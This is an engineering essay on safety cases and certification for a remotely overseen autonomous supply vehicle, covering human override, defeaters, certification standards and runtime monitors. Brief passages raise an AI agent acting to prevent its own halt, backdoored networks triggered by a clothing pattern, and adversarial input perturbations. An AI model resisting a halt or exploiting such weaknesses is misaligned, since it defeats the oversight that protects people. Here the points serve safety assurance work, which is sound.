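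If the trials show that operators often fail to notice people, the top claim becomes unsupported in this method, but not false. The case argues that the mechanic comes to no harm if all seven links hold. To conclude that he comes to harm if one of them fails would be "denying the antecedent", a logical mistake, because he might jump out of the way. A regulator should refuse an unsupported claim as firmly as a false one, but the distinction helps the developer see that the argument needs work before anyone concludes that the vehicle is dangerous.

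### Starting from failure

In eliminative argumentation, the author starts with the opposite claim, here that the operator cannot stop the vehicle in time, then lists everything that could make it true and tries to refute each item. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed the method from Francis Bacon's idea, published in 1620, of establishing a theory by refuting every reason it might be false.

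The positive case joins its claims with "and", because the person must appear on the screen, the operator must notice, and so on. The negative case joins the possible failures with "or", because any one of them is enough, so the author must refute them all to refute the case. In classical logic, this is equivalent to showing that every link holds, and both versions depend equally on having a complete list.

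In practice, the starting claim affects what evidence people look for. People who have to show that operators notice people tend to collect successes, but starting from "the operator doesn't notice" gives them a reason to ask about the last hour of a night shift. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive case with defeaters, but they accept negative arguments as a protection against confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. Whether searching for defeaters finds more faults is an empirical question.

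Their example is a newly installed electric light. The electrician argues that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A reviewer objects that these might work now and fail soon. The electrician can answer this objection for the bulb, which is a long-life LED, but it remains unanswered for the switch and the wiring. The case therefore needs a new branch about whether the parts will keep working. The argument for the supply vehicle needs one too, because all seven of its links describe the vehicle as it is today.

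### A defeater worked through to the end

Suppose a reviewer of the supply vehicle's case learns from the design of the operator's display that when the radio link is weak, the vehicle stops sending video and sends only a list of the objects that the network has marked. The operator's computer draws these objects as symbols on a plan of the road. If the network has missed the mechanic, he isn't on the list, and the operator sees an empty road.

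She attaches a defeater to the claim that the mechanic becomes visible. At this stage it is undercutting, because the developer's screen recordings don't support any claim about places where the link is weak. The developer made them close to the control room, where the link is strong.

The developer might reply that operators use the plan extremely well, responding to 999 of every 1,000 symbols. Even if this is true, it doesn't help the mechanic, who has no symbol. The safety case needs evidence of how often the operator catches people the network has missed, and a high response rate for people the network has detected doesn't provide it.

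Engineers take 50 recorded scenes in which the network missed someone and replay them through the display software. The plan shows none of the 50 people, while the ordinary video shows all but four, who are hidden by heavy rain. The defeater is now a rebutting one, because the claim is false whenever the display switches to the plan.

The developer therefore can't refute this doubt, and can't accept it as a residual doubt either, even though the link is weak for only 2% of driving time. If the network still misses one person in 1,000 during that time, multiplying that rate by 2% gives two failures in 100,000. The requirement allows only one in 100,000 from all causes together.

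That leaves changing the system. The developer removes the plan and sends the operator plain camera pictures that never pass through the network. If the link becomes too weak for video, the vehicle brakes. The original defeater no longer applies, because the network's mistakes can't remove anyone from the screen.

But the reviewer points out that the operator and the network still use the same cameras. In the replayed scenes, four people in 50 were invisible to both. Even a perfect operator would miss 8% of the people the network misses, or eight in 100,000 overall, which is eight times the limit.

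Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list it among the defeaters in a set of argument templates they wrote for Dstl. They illustrate the importance of independence with five sensors that are each right 90% of the time. If the sensors fail independently, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. If they all fail on the same scenes, the vote is right only 90% of the time, no better than a single sensor. They suggest feeding the check a different type of data or running it on a separate computer. The developer may also acknowledge some dependence and allow for it when judging confidence.

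For the supply vehicle, a separate computer would not help with rain on the lens. A thermal camera with its own line to the operator's screen might help, if tests showed that it could pick out a person in heavy rain. Suppose the developer decides the camera is too expensive and instead changes the claim so that the operating domain excludes heavy rain. The vehicle would then make fewer deliveries, and the developer would need evidence for a new claim, that something or someone reliably stops the vehicle when the rain gets heavy.

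The remaining scenes are too few to show that fewer than one person in 100 would be invisible in better weather, so the developer has to collect more. However many it collects, a person who steps out from behind a parked truck may still be hidden from every camera until it is too late. The developer can lower the speed limit near parked trucks and state the risk that remains, and someone with the authority to accept that risk can then do so.

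All of this should go on record. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form with spaces for the affected claim, the source of the doubt, its severity, what triggers it, who reviewed it, the mitigation and the residual risk. Two years later, an engineer who wants to save radio capacity may well propose replacing the video with a plan of the road, and the card would show why the previous plan had to be removed.

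### Radio, workload, stopping and updates

A lost or jammed link defeats the claim that the command arrives. The usual answer is to have the control station send a short signal several times a second and make the vehicle brake if it has received none for, say, one second. The claim then becomes that either the command arrives or the vehicle brakes by itself. In that second the vehicle covers 8 m of the 40 m that separated it from the mechanic. A shorter limit would reduce this distance but cause more needless stops when the radio briefly drops out. The signal should also depend on the video, because otherwise the link might carry the signal while the operator watches a frozen picture.

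With this arrangement, anyone who jams the radio can stop every vehicle on the base. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a similar attack in their templates, in which an adversary feeds the system inputs that force it into a degraded mode. The developer can't refute this defeater, because the vehicles are designed to brake when they lose contact. The army might accept it as a residual doubt on a guarded base in peacetime, but the same design would need a different argument on a supply route under fire, where a stationary vehicle is a target.

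A forged stop command has the same effect as jamming and is harder to recognise. Designers could have the system check stop commands lightly and restart commands strictly, because wrongly rejecting a stop may kill someone, while wrongly accepting one means a missed delivery. This approach also makes more sense on the base than under fire.

Forged video would be worse than either, since the operator might be watching a recording of an empty road. A National Academies study of how the US Air Force should test AI recommends that testers attack the availability, integrity and confidentiality of the AI component, in addition to the usual cybersecurity tests. To test the override, they should attack the operator's video feed in the same ways.

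Someone also has to check how the components work together. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that a safety board approves because its mechanical parts are reliable, while the security testers look only for familiar software weaknesses. Neither group asks whether a printed patch could make the robot's neural network cause a dangerous movement. On the supply vehicle, the radio team could approve the link and the brake team the brakes, while nobody is responsible for the operator's screen.

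Too many vehicles per operator is another defeater, and the original trials may have missed it by giving each operator a single screen. An operator who watches four vehicles in turn, for one second each, leaves each screen unwatched for three seconds at a time. A vehicle covers 24 m in that time, leaving 16 m of the original 40 m for everything else. With twelve vehicles, the gap is 11 seconds, in which a vehicle covers 88 m.

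An alarm could direct the operator to the right screen, but it would have to come from something independent of the network, which has missed the mechanic and so would not trigger an alarm for him. Without an independent alarm, the developer would have to limit the number of vehicles in the claim, perhaps to one.

Stopping the supply vehicle can itself cause harm. Suppose a soldier drives a truck 10 m behind it at the same speed. If she takes 1.5 s to react, her truck travels 12 m before it begins to brake, and with equally good brakes it will hit the supply vehicle. The developer can require a longer gap, but then needs evidence that drivers keep it. The developer also has to keep the vehicle off roads where it would block ambulances if it stopped, or show that a crew can move it quickly enough.

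A software update can invalidate evidence that was good when the developer collected it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a program that judges whether a system has passed its tests. The evidence that the program is sound comes from the system's previous version, and the requirements have changed slightly since then. They conclude that the evidence has no value for the new version unless more is known about the changes.

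An improvement can have this effect too. Suppose an updated network is tested on the original 50 scenes, from before the developer ruled out heavy rain. It recognises 40 of the 50 people previously missed, all of them plainly visible on video, and misses nobody new. The ten still missed include the four whom the operator can't see either, so a perfect operator now catches 60% of the people the network misses, down from 92%. The vehicle is no more dangerous than before, and with a real operator it is probably safer. But the claim about the operator is now wrong, and a developer who combined the new network's lower miss rate with the old 92% would greatly understate the risk.

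The brake tests remain valid after this update, as long as it didn't change the halt mechanism. The evidence about what the operator can see needs replacing, because it came from scenes on which the old network failed. Kapusta and colleagues treat this maintenance as a separate phase, after preparing for assurance and establishing it, and require a plan for it. In their framework, assurance depends on retesting the system, either at intervals or after particular events. Retesting after an event requires the owner to know that it has occurred, but Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that outside companies may give no notice when they update the models an application relies on. The owner therefore can't assume that the system in service is still the one the case describes. For the supply vehicle, the simplest protection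 is to refuse any update that hasn't come through the army's own approval.

### Where published arguments put the operator

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their Dstl templates with a very similar vehicle in mind, one that carries equipment over roads and grass. In the templates, simpler components called guards check a learned sensor, and conventional software slows, halts or turns back the vehicle if something is wrong. They discuss the guards in detail and list more than a dozen defeaters. One is that a person might serve as a guard, or have to take over when the guards fail. They call this important but leave it out of scope. They also say that remote monitoring would probably need trained staff and may not work in every situation. A developer can borrow a good deal from the templates when arguing about the sensor and the halt, but has to write the argument about the operator without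 them.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, sets out a "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument with separate parts for the ethics of using a system, the safety of the whole system, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. It puts human oversight in the part about the whole system, along with controls such as redundancy and monitoring. This is the right place, since most of the seven links have little to do with the network. If the vehicle ran on an agent built on a language model, the developer would also have to answer the defeater that the system may act to prevent a halt.

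Habli and colleagues also explain why oversight can fail even when a case assumes it. People may not be able to see why the AI made a decision, or they may work in an organisation where they don't feel safe disagreeing with it. For example, if a supervisor makes an operator justify every stop that turns out to be unnecessary, the operator will hesitate next time. Tests of the console wouldn't reveal this reluctance, but records of how managers responded to the last fifty unnecessary stops might.

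She may also hesitate because she trusts the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown's CSET, links such over-reliance on AI and autonomous systems to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

*AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety argument that includes this problem. Operators on the ground check data from a robotic arm used in human spaceflight for signs of failure, and the argument is about adding an AI system that also looks for anomalies. The team used eliminative argumentation and developed the argument alongside the system. They consider the risk that operators become complacent and leave the monitoring to the AI. They also include the defeater that operators become desensitised to the AI's reports because too many are false alarms.

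The two risks call for different evidence. For complacency, the team would need to know what operators do when the AI misses something. For desensitisation, it would need to know how often the AI raises a false alarm and how operators respond after many of them. The supply vehicle's operator could be prone to both, ignoring alarms but also assuming the road is empty when no alarm sounds.

*Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, slides, September 2025) shows part of the same argument. One branch contains the claim that the AI's actions are bounded, and another the claim that adding it reduces the overall safety risk. Rule-based checks and manual review continue alongside the AI. This argument is easier to make than the supply vehicle's, because people were already doing the job without the AI. But the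 risk comparison holds only if they keep doing it equally well once the AI is there, and complacency would defeat that assumption.

The slides mark the answer to one of the human-factors defeaters as undeveloped. They also show a training manual as evidence. By Bloomfield and Rushby's test, a manual is weak evidence about whether operators stay alert, since it would exist either way.

The team also could not yet tell how many false alarms operators would face. In the largest set of preliminary tests, with 3,970 cases, the better models caught 96.7% of anomalies and correctly recognised 50% of normal events. These percentages fit the overall pass rate of 96.6% only if around ten of the cases were normal events, which is far too few to estimate a false alarm rate. If half of all normal events did set off an alarm in operation, it would badly strain operators' patience.

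## Standards analysis: which certification assumptions fail for learned components

The developer of the supply vehicle can support the claim that the vehicle obeys a stop command by building the brakes and their software to a recognised standard. This doesn't work for the network that detects people, because certification standards rely on assumptions that mostly hold for hand-written software but fail, in different ways, for learned components. When a standard can no longer assure some part of the machine's behaviour, the operator tends to be expected to catch the errors.

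### How DO-178C builds confidence

DO-178C (2011), known in Europe as ED-12C, is the standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software. Engineers first work out the worst effect that a software failure could have. That effect sets the software's level, which determines how much evidence the regulator requires.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
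|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as a small number of deaths | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a heavy extra workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code |

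Suppose the developer applies Level A to the software between the vehicle's radio and its brakes. The engineers start with a high-level requirement that the vehicle brake if the operator commands a stop or the link fails. They refine it into low-level requirements that a programmer can turn into code without further information, such as "if no valid signal has arrived for 1.0 s, set the brake demand to maximum". They record which lines of code carry out each requirement and which requirement justifies each line. Testers write tests from the requirements, so that the tests don't repeat the programmer's misunderstandings.

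Structural coverage checks all of this by measuring which parts of the code ran during the tests. Suppose every test passes but six lines never ran. A programmer added them as a workshop mode so that mechanics could move the vehicle without a radio, and this mode ignores stop commands. No requirement mentions the mode, so no tester would have thought to test it, but the coverage measurement still finds it.

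Level A also requires evidence that each condition affects the decision by itself. For "brake if the operator commands a stop or the link fails", three tests are enough: neither condition true, only the first true, and only the second true. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the code would fail two of the three. For *n* conditions, *n* + 1 tests are usually enough, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

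Even at Level A, developers do not test every possible combination of inputs. A program with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and a computer that tried a million of them each second would need more than 580,000 years. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), which lists "kill" switches as a mitigation, states that testing AI in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible, as it already was for complex conventional components, and that testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance".

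Regulators accept a few thousand tests of the brake software because they have other reasons to think it will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. Somebody wrote down every intended behaviour, a short piece of code produces each one, and the coverage measurement found nothing else. Learned components fail certification because most of these reasons do not apply to them, not because nobody can test them exhaustively.

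### Repeatability, and where it is lost

Many people think learned components are hard to certify because they behave randomly. According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system operates deterministically and safely. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, describes AI on its *WG-114* page as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

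Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, confirms that this description is mostly wrong for a frozen network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, go further in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They call the outputs "neither random nor unpredictable" because they are statistically consistent with the training data. That is reasonable as a claim about averages, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know what the network will do with the next image. Adelard describes the output as often "a poorly behaved function of the inputs".

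One reason repeatability can still fail is that computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, but doing the subtraction first leaves 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum into many parts and may combine them in whatever order they finish. The difference is usually tiny, but if the supply vehicle brakes whenever the network's score for a person exceeds 0.5, it will brake at 0.5000001 and not at 0.4999999.

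A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it is usually designed to draw one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can make the software always choose the most likely one, but the output may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers. The number of requests the server processed together varied, which changed the order in which it added numbers. After they rewrote the arithmetic to avoid this, all 1,000 answers were identical.

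Certification assumptions fail most seriously when a component keeps learning in service. If a network's weights change with each day's driving, engineers have not tested the version in use the next day. Adelard says the developer would have to demonstrate that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

Engineers should try to keep repeatability, because it makes the operator easier to test. With a frozen network, they can collect scenes in which it missed someone and show them to forty operators, knowing that it will miss the same people on every replay. If the network's outputs vary, each replay is only a sample, and the engineers need many more replays to learn how the operator and the machine perform together.

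### Requirements and traceability

DO-178C assumes that someone can specify what the software should do with every input. This soon becomes impractical for a requirement such as "mark all people", because the specification would have to cover a soldier under a tarpaulin, a pair of boots behind a wheel, a reflection in a window and a life-size figure on a recruiting poster. Adelard points out that if engineers could state the right answer for every input, they could probably program the function without AI.

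The training images act as the specification instead, and they may specify something nobody intended. Adelard gives the example of a network meant to find anomalies in medical X-rays that learns to recognise a hospital's name, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital.

The usual substitute is a requirement about performance under stated conditions, such as that the network marks 999 of every 1,000 people within 40 m, by day, in no more than light rain. Engineers can test this, but they also have to justify the data. Adelard proposes asking whether the data are relevant to the use, trustworthy, and sufficient to cover the conditions. Where AI replaces an existing method, the Military Aviation Authority suggests that a target of "globally at least equivalent" performance may be appropriate. Because "globally" refers to overall performance, a network could meet this target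 while being worse than a human driver at dusk, if it were far better at noon.

When a learned component has no specification, the operator's task is poorly specified too. An operator told to stop the vehicle when it goes wrong needs to be able to recognise when that is happening. Adelard notes that an AI system may behave correctly in a way that looks like a failure, and so provoke an unnecessary intervention. Methods for predicting human error also need detailed descriptions of the system and clear success criteria for each task.

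The developer can avoid some of this by telling the operator to press stop whenever a person is in the vehicle's path and the vehicle isn't visibly slowing. The operator can follow that instruction by watching the road, without knowing anything about neural networks. It will cause some needless stops, and the developer has to show that the army will tolerate them.

Tracing fails for a related reason. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, perhaps ten million of them, and no one can say which requirement a given weight serves. Engineers can trace and review the short program that runs the network, and even prove that it won't crash, but that program consists mainly of loops that multiply and add.

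Regulators and standards committees offer traceability of the development process instead. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to document everything from raw data collection to the delivered model. An auditor can then confirm which images and training run produced the network in the vehicle. This helps engineers find the cause of a fault, for example if someone labelled a batch of kneeling people as luggage. But a complete record of how the network was developed doesn't show that it does only what it should.

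Engineers would have caught the workshop mode by tracing in both directions and checking coverage. No comparable method would catch a hidden function in a network. Adelard warns that developers often start from another company's trained model, which may come with little information about its data. The model may also contain a backdoor, accidental or malicious, that makes it misbehave in particular circumstances. An enemy who knows that a certain pattern on a jacket makes the network ignore the wearer can choose when to use it, for example during a shift change or while jamming the radio. The assurance case for the override then can't treat the network's failures as unrelated to the times when the operator is distracted or cut off.

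### Coverage and nearby tests

Structural coverage of a neural network is easy to achieve and gives engineers almost no information. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every neuron is active to some degree on every input, so a single test can give 100% coverage. A photograph of an empty road would be enough, because the program runs the same loops for every image and has no separate branch for people in rain capes that a tester might forget.

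A stricter measure could look at which neurons are on together. In many networks, a neuron outputs a signal if its total is positive and zero otherwise, so it behaves somewhat like a branch in a program. With 1,000 such neurons, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) on-off patterns. Many can never occur, but the rest are still far too many to test.

Engineers can cover the operating domain. They might list five kinds of light, four of weather, six of clothing, five postures and four distances, which makes 2,400 combinations, and then check that the test images include each one. The images would have to include, for example, a mechanic in a hooded cape kneeling in drizzle at dusk. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for something similar called data completeness, meaning that the data must cover the valid range of inputs.

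The most useful property of code coverage is that it can reveal what nobody thought of, as it did with the workshop mode. Coverage of a table of conditions lacks this property because the table contains only what its writers thought of. For example, none of the 2,400 combinations includes a person carrying a large sheet of plywood with just their feet showing. The operator is supposed to catch this sort of surprise, but if the developer plans the operator trials from the same table, neither the evidence for the network nor the evidence for the operator will cover it. Someone who hasn't seen the table should choose some of the scenes.

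Certification also relies on test results holding for nearby untested inputs. Testers divide the possible inputs into ranges that the program handles alike, then try a few values in each range and at its edges. If brake software works at 3 m/s and at 8 m/s, and the code does nothing different in between, it will work at 5 m/s.

A simplified calculation shows why images are different. Suppose part of the network's score is a weighted sum over 10,000 pixels, with each weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Randomly changing every pixel by one shade of grey, up or down, typically moves the sum by about 1. If each change instead matches the sign of its pixel's weight, the sum moves by 100, though the changes are still invisible. Testers who add random noise will almost never produce this case, but an attacker who knows the weights can calculate it directly.

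In its guidance, EASA asks applicants for measurable generalisation bounds, which limit how far a model's performance on new data may fall short of its performance on training data. The FAA asks for measurements of sensitivity to small changes in the input. Both are useful, but a generalisation bound usually applies to average performance. If 1% of the images are taken at dusk, a network that misses one person in 20 at dusk and one in 2,000 at other times still misses only about one in 1,000 overall.

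Human detection performance varies more smoothly with conditions than a network's. An operator who can see a mechanic at 30 m in light rain can almost certainly see him at 29 m, so a modest number of trials gives some evidence about performance in conditions between those tested, though little about the eighth hour of a shift. Operators expect the same smoothness from the machine. Someone who has just watched the vehicle brake for one pedestrian will assume that it will brake for the next one, ten seconds later and a metre to the left, but the network's behaviour doesn't justify that inference.

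### Listing failures and duplicating parts

Safety engineers normally list the ways each part of a system can fail. A brake valve can stick open, stick closed, respond slowly or leak. For each failure, they work out its effect, how to detect it and what to do next.

If a learned component's output is simple, a developer can list the ways it might fail, but not when each failure will happen. The supply vehicle's network can miss a person, mark a person who isn't there, or put the mark in the wrong place or on the wrong kind of object. Adelard accepts that a developer may have some confidence that such a list is complete where the outputs are limited. For a system that plans its own sequences of actions, Adelard thinks even the list of possible actions is unlikely to be complete.

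Engineers who know how the valve fails can work out what a failure will look like, so they can fit a pressure gauge and train the operator to read it. Adelard compares AI failures to illnesses, which have causes and symptoms, but notes that some failures produce no observable symptoms. Missing the mechanic is one such failure, because the vehicle drives exactly as it would on an empty road. The operator can notice the failure only by seeing the mechanic, so he has to watch the road rather than the vehicle's status display. Adelard also expects surprises to be more common on inputs that were rare in training, including those produced when another part has failed. A developer should therefore test the operator with a cracked lens or a drifting camera mount, because the operator is then more likely to have to intervene and may have a worse picture to work from.

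Duplicating parts is the standard remedy for hardware that wears out at random. If one brake circuit fails on one trip in 10,000 and a second circuit fails independently at the same rate, both fail on one trip in 100 million. Copying software doesn't give this protection, because two copies contain the same mistakes. Even separately written programs are less independent than they look. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

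Certifiers already distrusted claims of software independence, and learned components make the problem worse. Adelard considers training several networks on the same images in a different order, or on different subsets of them. The effect is unpredictable, so the developer would have to repeat the tests for every version. All the versions would still share any wrong labels or missing requirements.

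In the previous worked example, an operator and a network lost sight of the scene together because they used the same cameras. A shared cause can also affect a whole fleet. Suppose one operator supervises four vehicles, and the safety case assumes that at most one needs stopping at any moment. Then the army issues a new winter camouflage, and all four networks start missing the people who wear it. The vehicles no longer need stopping at random times but on the same morning, possibly within the same few seconds, and the operator can look at only one of them. A single command that halts all four would help if the operator realises in time that they share the problem.

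### Changing an approved design

An approval applies to a particular version. When engineers change conventional software, they analyse which parts the change can affect and repeat the tests for those parts, so a correction to the headlight code doesn't usually require new brake tests.

A network offers no such separation, because training adjusts weights that contribute to the answer for every image. Adelard says engineers should expect a change to remove some errors and introduce others, possibly with no apparent connection to what they changed. Suppose the old network missed ten people in the test images and the new one misses eight. The engineers may have fixed two failures, or fixed nine and created seven. In the second case, operators who had learned over several months where the old network failed would be watching for nine failures that no longer happen and would have no experience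 of the seven new ones. Their training would need repeating, and probably the trials too.

In its notice, the Military Aviation Authority recommends that early applications use models that remain fixed, and warns that systems which adapt in service would bring "significant certification challenges". The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and its first approvals will cover only the learned kind. For uncrewed aircraft outside its certified category, the Military Aviation Authority expects adaptation to leave an assurance deficit, and suggests manual overrides and "kill" switches in that case. An override is a poor remedy for this deficit unless it works however the system has changed. A stop command that cuts the fuel might meet that condition, but an override that relies on a person recognising a failure probably doesn't, because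 the failures keep changing.

Freezing a network's weights does not completely fix its design, because engineers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it for a small processor in the vehicle, often with less precise numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies, and that engineers can check whether the converted network matches the original only once it is running in its wider system. The operator trials should therefore use failures of the converted network rather than failures of the original in the laboratory.

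The operating environment also changes. Conventional software should work anywhere within its specified conditions, however often each condition occurs. Adelard explains that a trained model tends to do best on whatever was common in its training data, so a claim about its performance also depends on how often each condition occurs in use. If the base moves its deliveries from the afternoon to the early morning, the average miss rate can rise even if every trip stays within the operating domain. The operator then has more misses to catch, in worse light, under an unchanged safety case.

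### The driver as a safety measure

ISO 26262, a widely used standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, already takes human control into account. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm, which it calls controllability. If a fault could kill and the situation is common, the standard requires its highest level of rigour, D, when fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. The level falls to C if between 90% and 99% could, and to B if 99% or more could.

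A claim that people can control a fault therefore reduces the evidence required for the machine. This is reasonable for the faults the standard was written to cover. When a fault makes the steering pull to the left, the driver is already holding the wheel, feels the pull at once, and steers the other way. Even so, the evidence for the claim can be weak. For the middle rating, the standard's guidance accepts a trial in which 20 of 20 attempts succeed, which shows only that the success rate is at least about 85%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

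Hardly any of this applies to the supply vehicle. Its operator feels nothing, holds no wheel, and gets no signal that anything is wrong. When the network misses a person, nothing has gone wrong in the sense ISO 26262 uses, because the network is running exactly as its engineers built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with harm from functions that work as built but aren't good enough. In the earlier example, the operator needs to stop the vehicle for 99 of every 100 people the network misses, which happens to match the threshold for level B. But the standard's figure is the share of drivers who could cope with a fault they can feel, so a developer can't apply an ordinary car's rating to someone watching a screen.

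Aviation also relies on people in this way. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation that recommends cruising altitudes with a small neural network, and agreed with the FAA on how to show that the network complies with the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it counts as Level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. This seems right, because a pilot has minutes to consider an altitude and other means of checking it, and a bad recommendation mostly wastes fuel. It also fits the order NASA (2023) proposed, which starts with simple uses that can't affect safety and then moves to functions with clear requirements, a way to check the output and a way to intervene. The supply vehicle's network has no clear requirements, and only someone looking at the same road can check its output.

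Adelard's nuclear report shows how much can depend on the operator. It concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software, measured for example as a probability of failure on demand. The British nuclear regulator normally looks for excellent development practice and independent checks of the finished product. Adelard finds that AI weakens both, because there is no agreed good practice for developing it and the independent checks consist largely of black-box testing.

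The developer has three arguments left: that the AI's failures don't matter, that something else prevents the harm, or that the AI removes bigger risks than it introduces. The first doesn't work for the supply vehicle. The third might work on a road where human drivers would come under fire, but not on a quiet base. So the developer needs something else to prevent the harm. A simpler automatic monitor may help, but Adelard thinks a conventional system is unlikely to be able to take over the AI's task, and that any handover will probably be to a human.

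The same report warns that organisations often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame for errors they had little chance of spotting. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That question is better than the one in ISO 26262, which assumes that the driver already knows something has failed.

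If a developer wrongly rates a hazard as easy for the operator to control, the error affects more than the override, because the rest of the system will have been built and tested to a lower level than it needed. The claim about the operator therefore has to be settled before anyone chooses the level.

### The replacements so far

The older general standards do not yet adequately cover AI. IEC 61508, the basis for many industry standards for safety-related electronics, advises against using AI to correct faults above its lowest safety level. The IET's guidance acknowledges a gap between how engineers build AI and what such standards recommend. It offers ten "pillars of assurance", on subjects such as data, security and human factors, for use alongside IEC 61508, but says that following them may not be enough to comply with the law.

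ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure the first with existing standards and the second with additional methods, but no adequate methods are known for the third. The report also sorts uses of AI by how directly the AI affects safety. These classifications can help start a discussion with a regulator, but as a technical report, it contains no requirements. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would include requirements.

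ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends the automotive standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI, so it covers both faults and networks that perform inadequately even without a fault. It sets out separate life cycles for the AI system and its data, and calls for an assurance argument and monitoring on the road. ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) when a need is urgent and there isn't yet enough agreement for a full standard.

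The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the closest to an assurance case. The Military Aviation Authority lists it as guidance that applicants may consider. Its six stages are defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each comes with a template for part of the argument. For the supply vehicle, the developer would start from "the vehicle brakes for people within 40 m" and turn it into a testable requirement, such as marking every standing person more than 30 pixels tall within three frames. AMLAS takes the component's requirements from the safety analysis of the whole system. If that analysis uses an assumed operator catch rate of 99 people in 100, the developer can complete all six stages without testing that rate.

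European aviation rules are still in draft. EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to each area of aviation. The conference paper from September 2026 lists only the first proposal.

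Alongside the rulemaking, EASA issues concept papers that tell applicants what it expects. At first it will accept only models that engineers train beforehand on labelled examples, and only at the equivalent of Levels C and D. EASA (2026) released a third version for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to operations where the human user is remote or absent. A remote operator with a stop button would be a good case for testing the new material.

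ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324, would take the place of DO-178C. EUROCAE and SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019, which began with *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an SAE study of how and why the existing standards can't reliably cover AI. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* compared other standards and guidelines with the committee's own list of objectives and found only three that covered more than half of it, so borrowing from them would not have been enough.

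The draft treats the model and the processing around it as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". Developers set requirements for this unit, manage its data, train and verify the model, and then confirm that it still performs as well on the aircraft's hardware. DO-178C then applies as before. The approach seems sound because it keeps the old rules wherever they still work. The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished product. The objection is serious for an override, because the number of people an operator has to catch depends on how often the finished network misses them, however carefully developers built it.

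Publication of the standard keeps slipping. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the FAA, still gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's list of documents shows a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and supporting documents due in mid-2027. The description of the document has also become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called it a "process standard", while the current title uses the word "considerations".

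The first edition will go no higher than Level C. By aviation's definitions, missing a person on the road would probably count as Level B or higher, so the supply vehicle's network would not qualify. A developer could argue for Level C on the grounds that the operator will stop the vehicle. If that argument succeeded, the draft would apply, but human factors are outside its scope, so it would not test the claim about the operator. The committee is preparing a separate report on human factors, which is also still a draft.

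## Proof and architecture: monitors, safe states and the time available to intervene

A developer who can't show that the network detects everyone may still be able to show that the vehicle stops in time when the network fails. Developers usually do this by adding a runtime monitor, a simpler and separately assured component that checks the system as it runs and can force a safe action. Engineers can often prove how a monitor with a few hundred lines of code will behave, which is rarely possible for a large neural network. The Military Aviation Authority suggests using monitors built with traditional techniques to bound the behaviour of an aircraft that contains AI.

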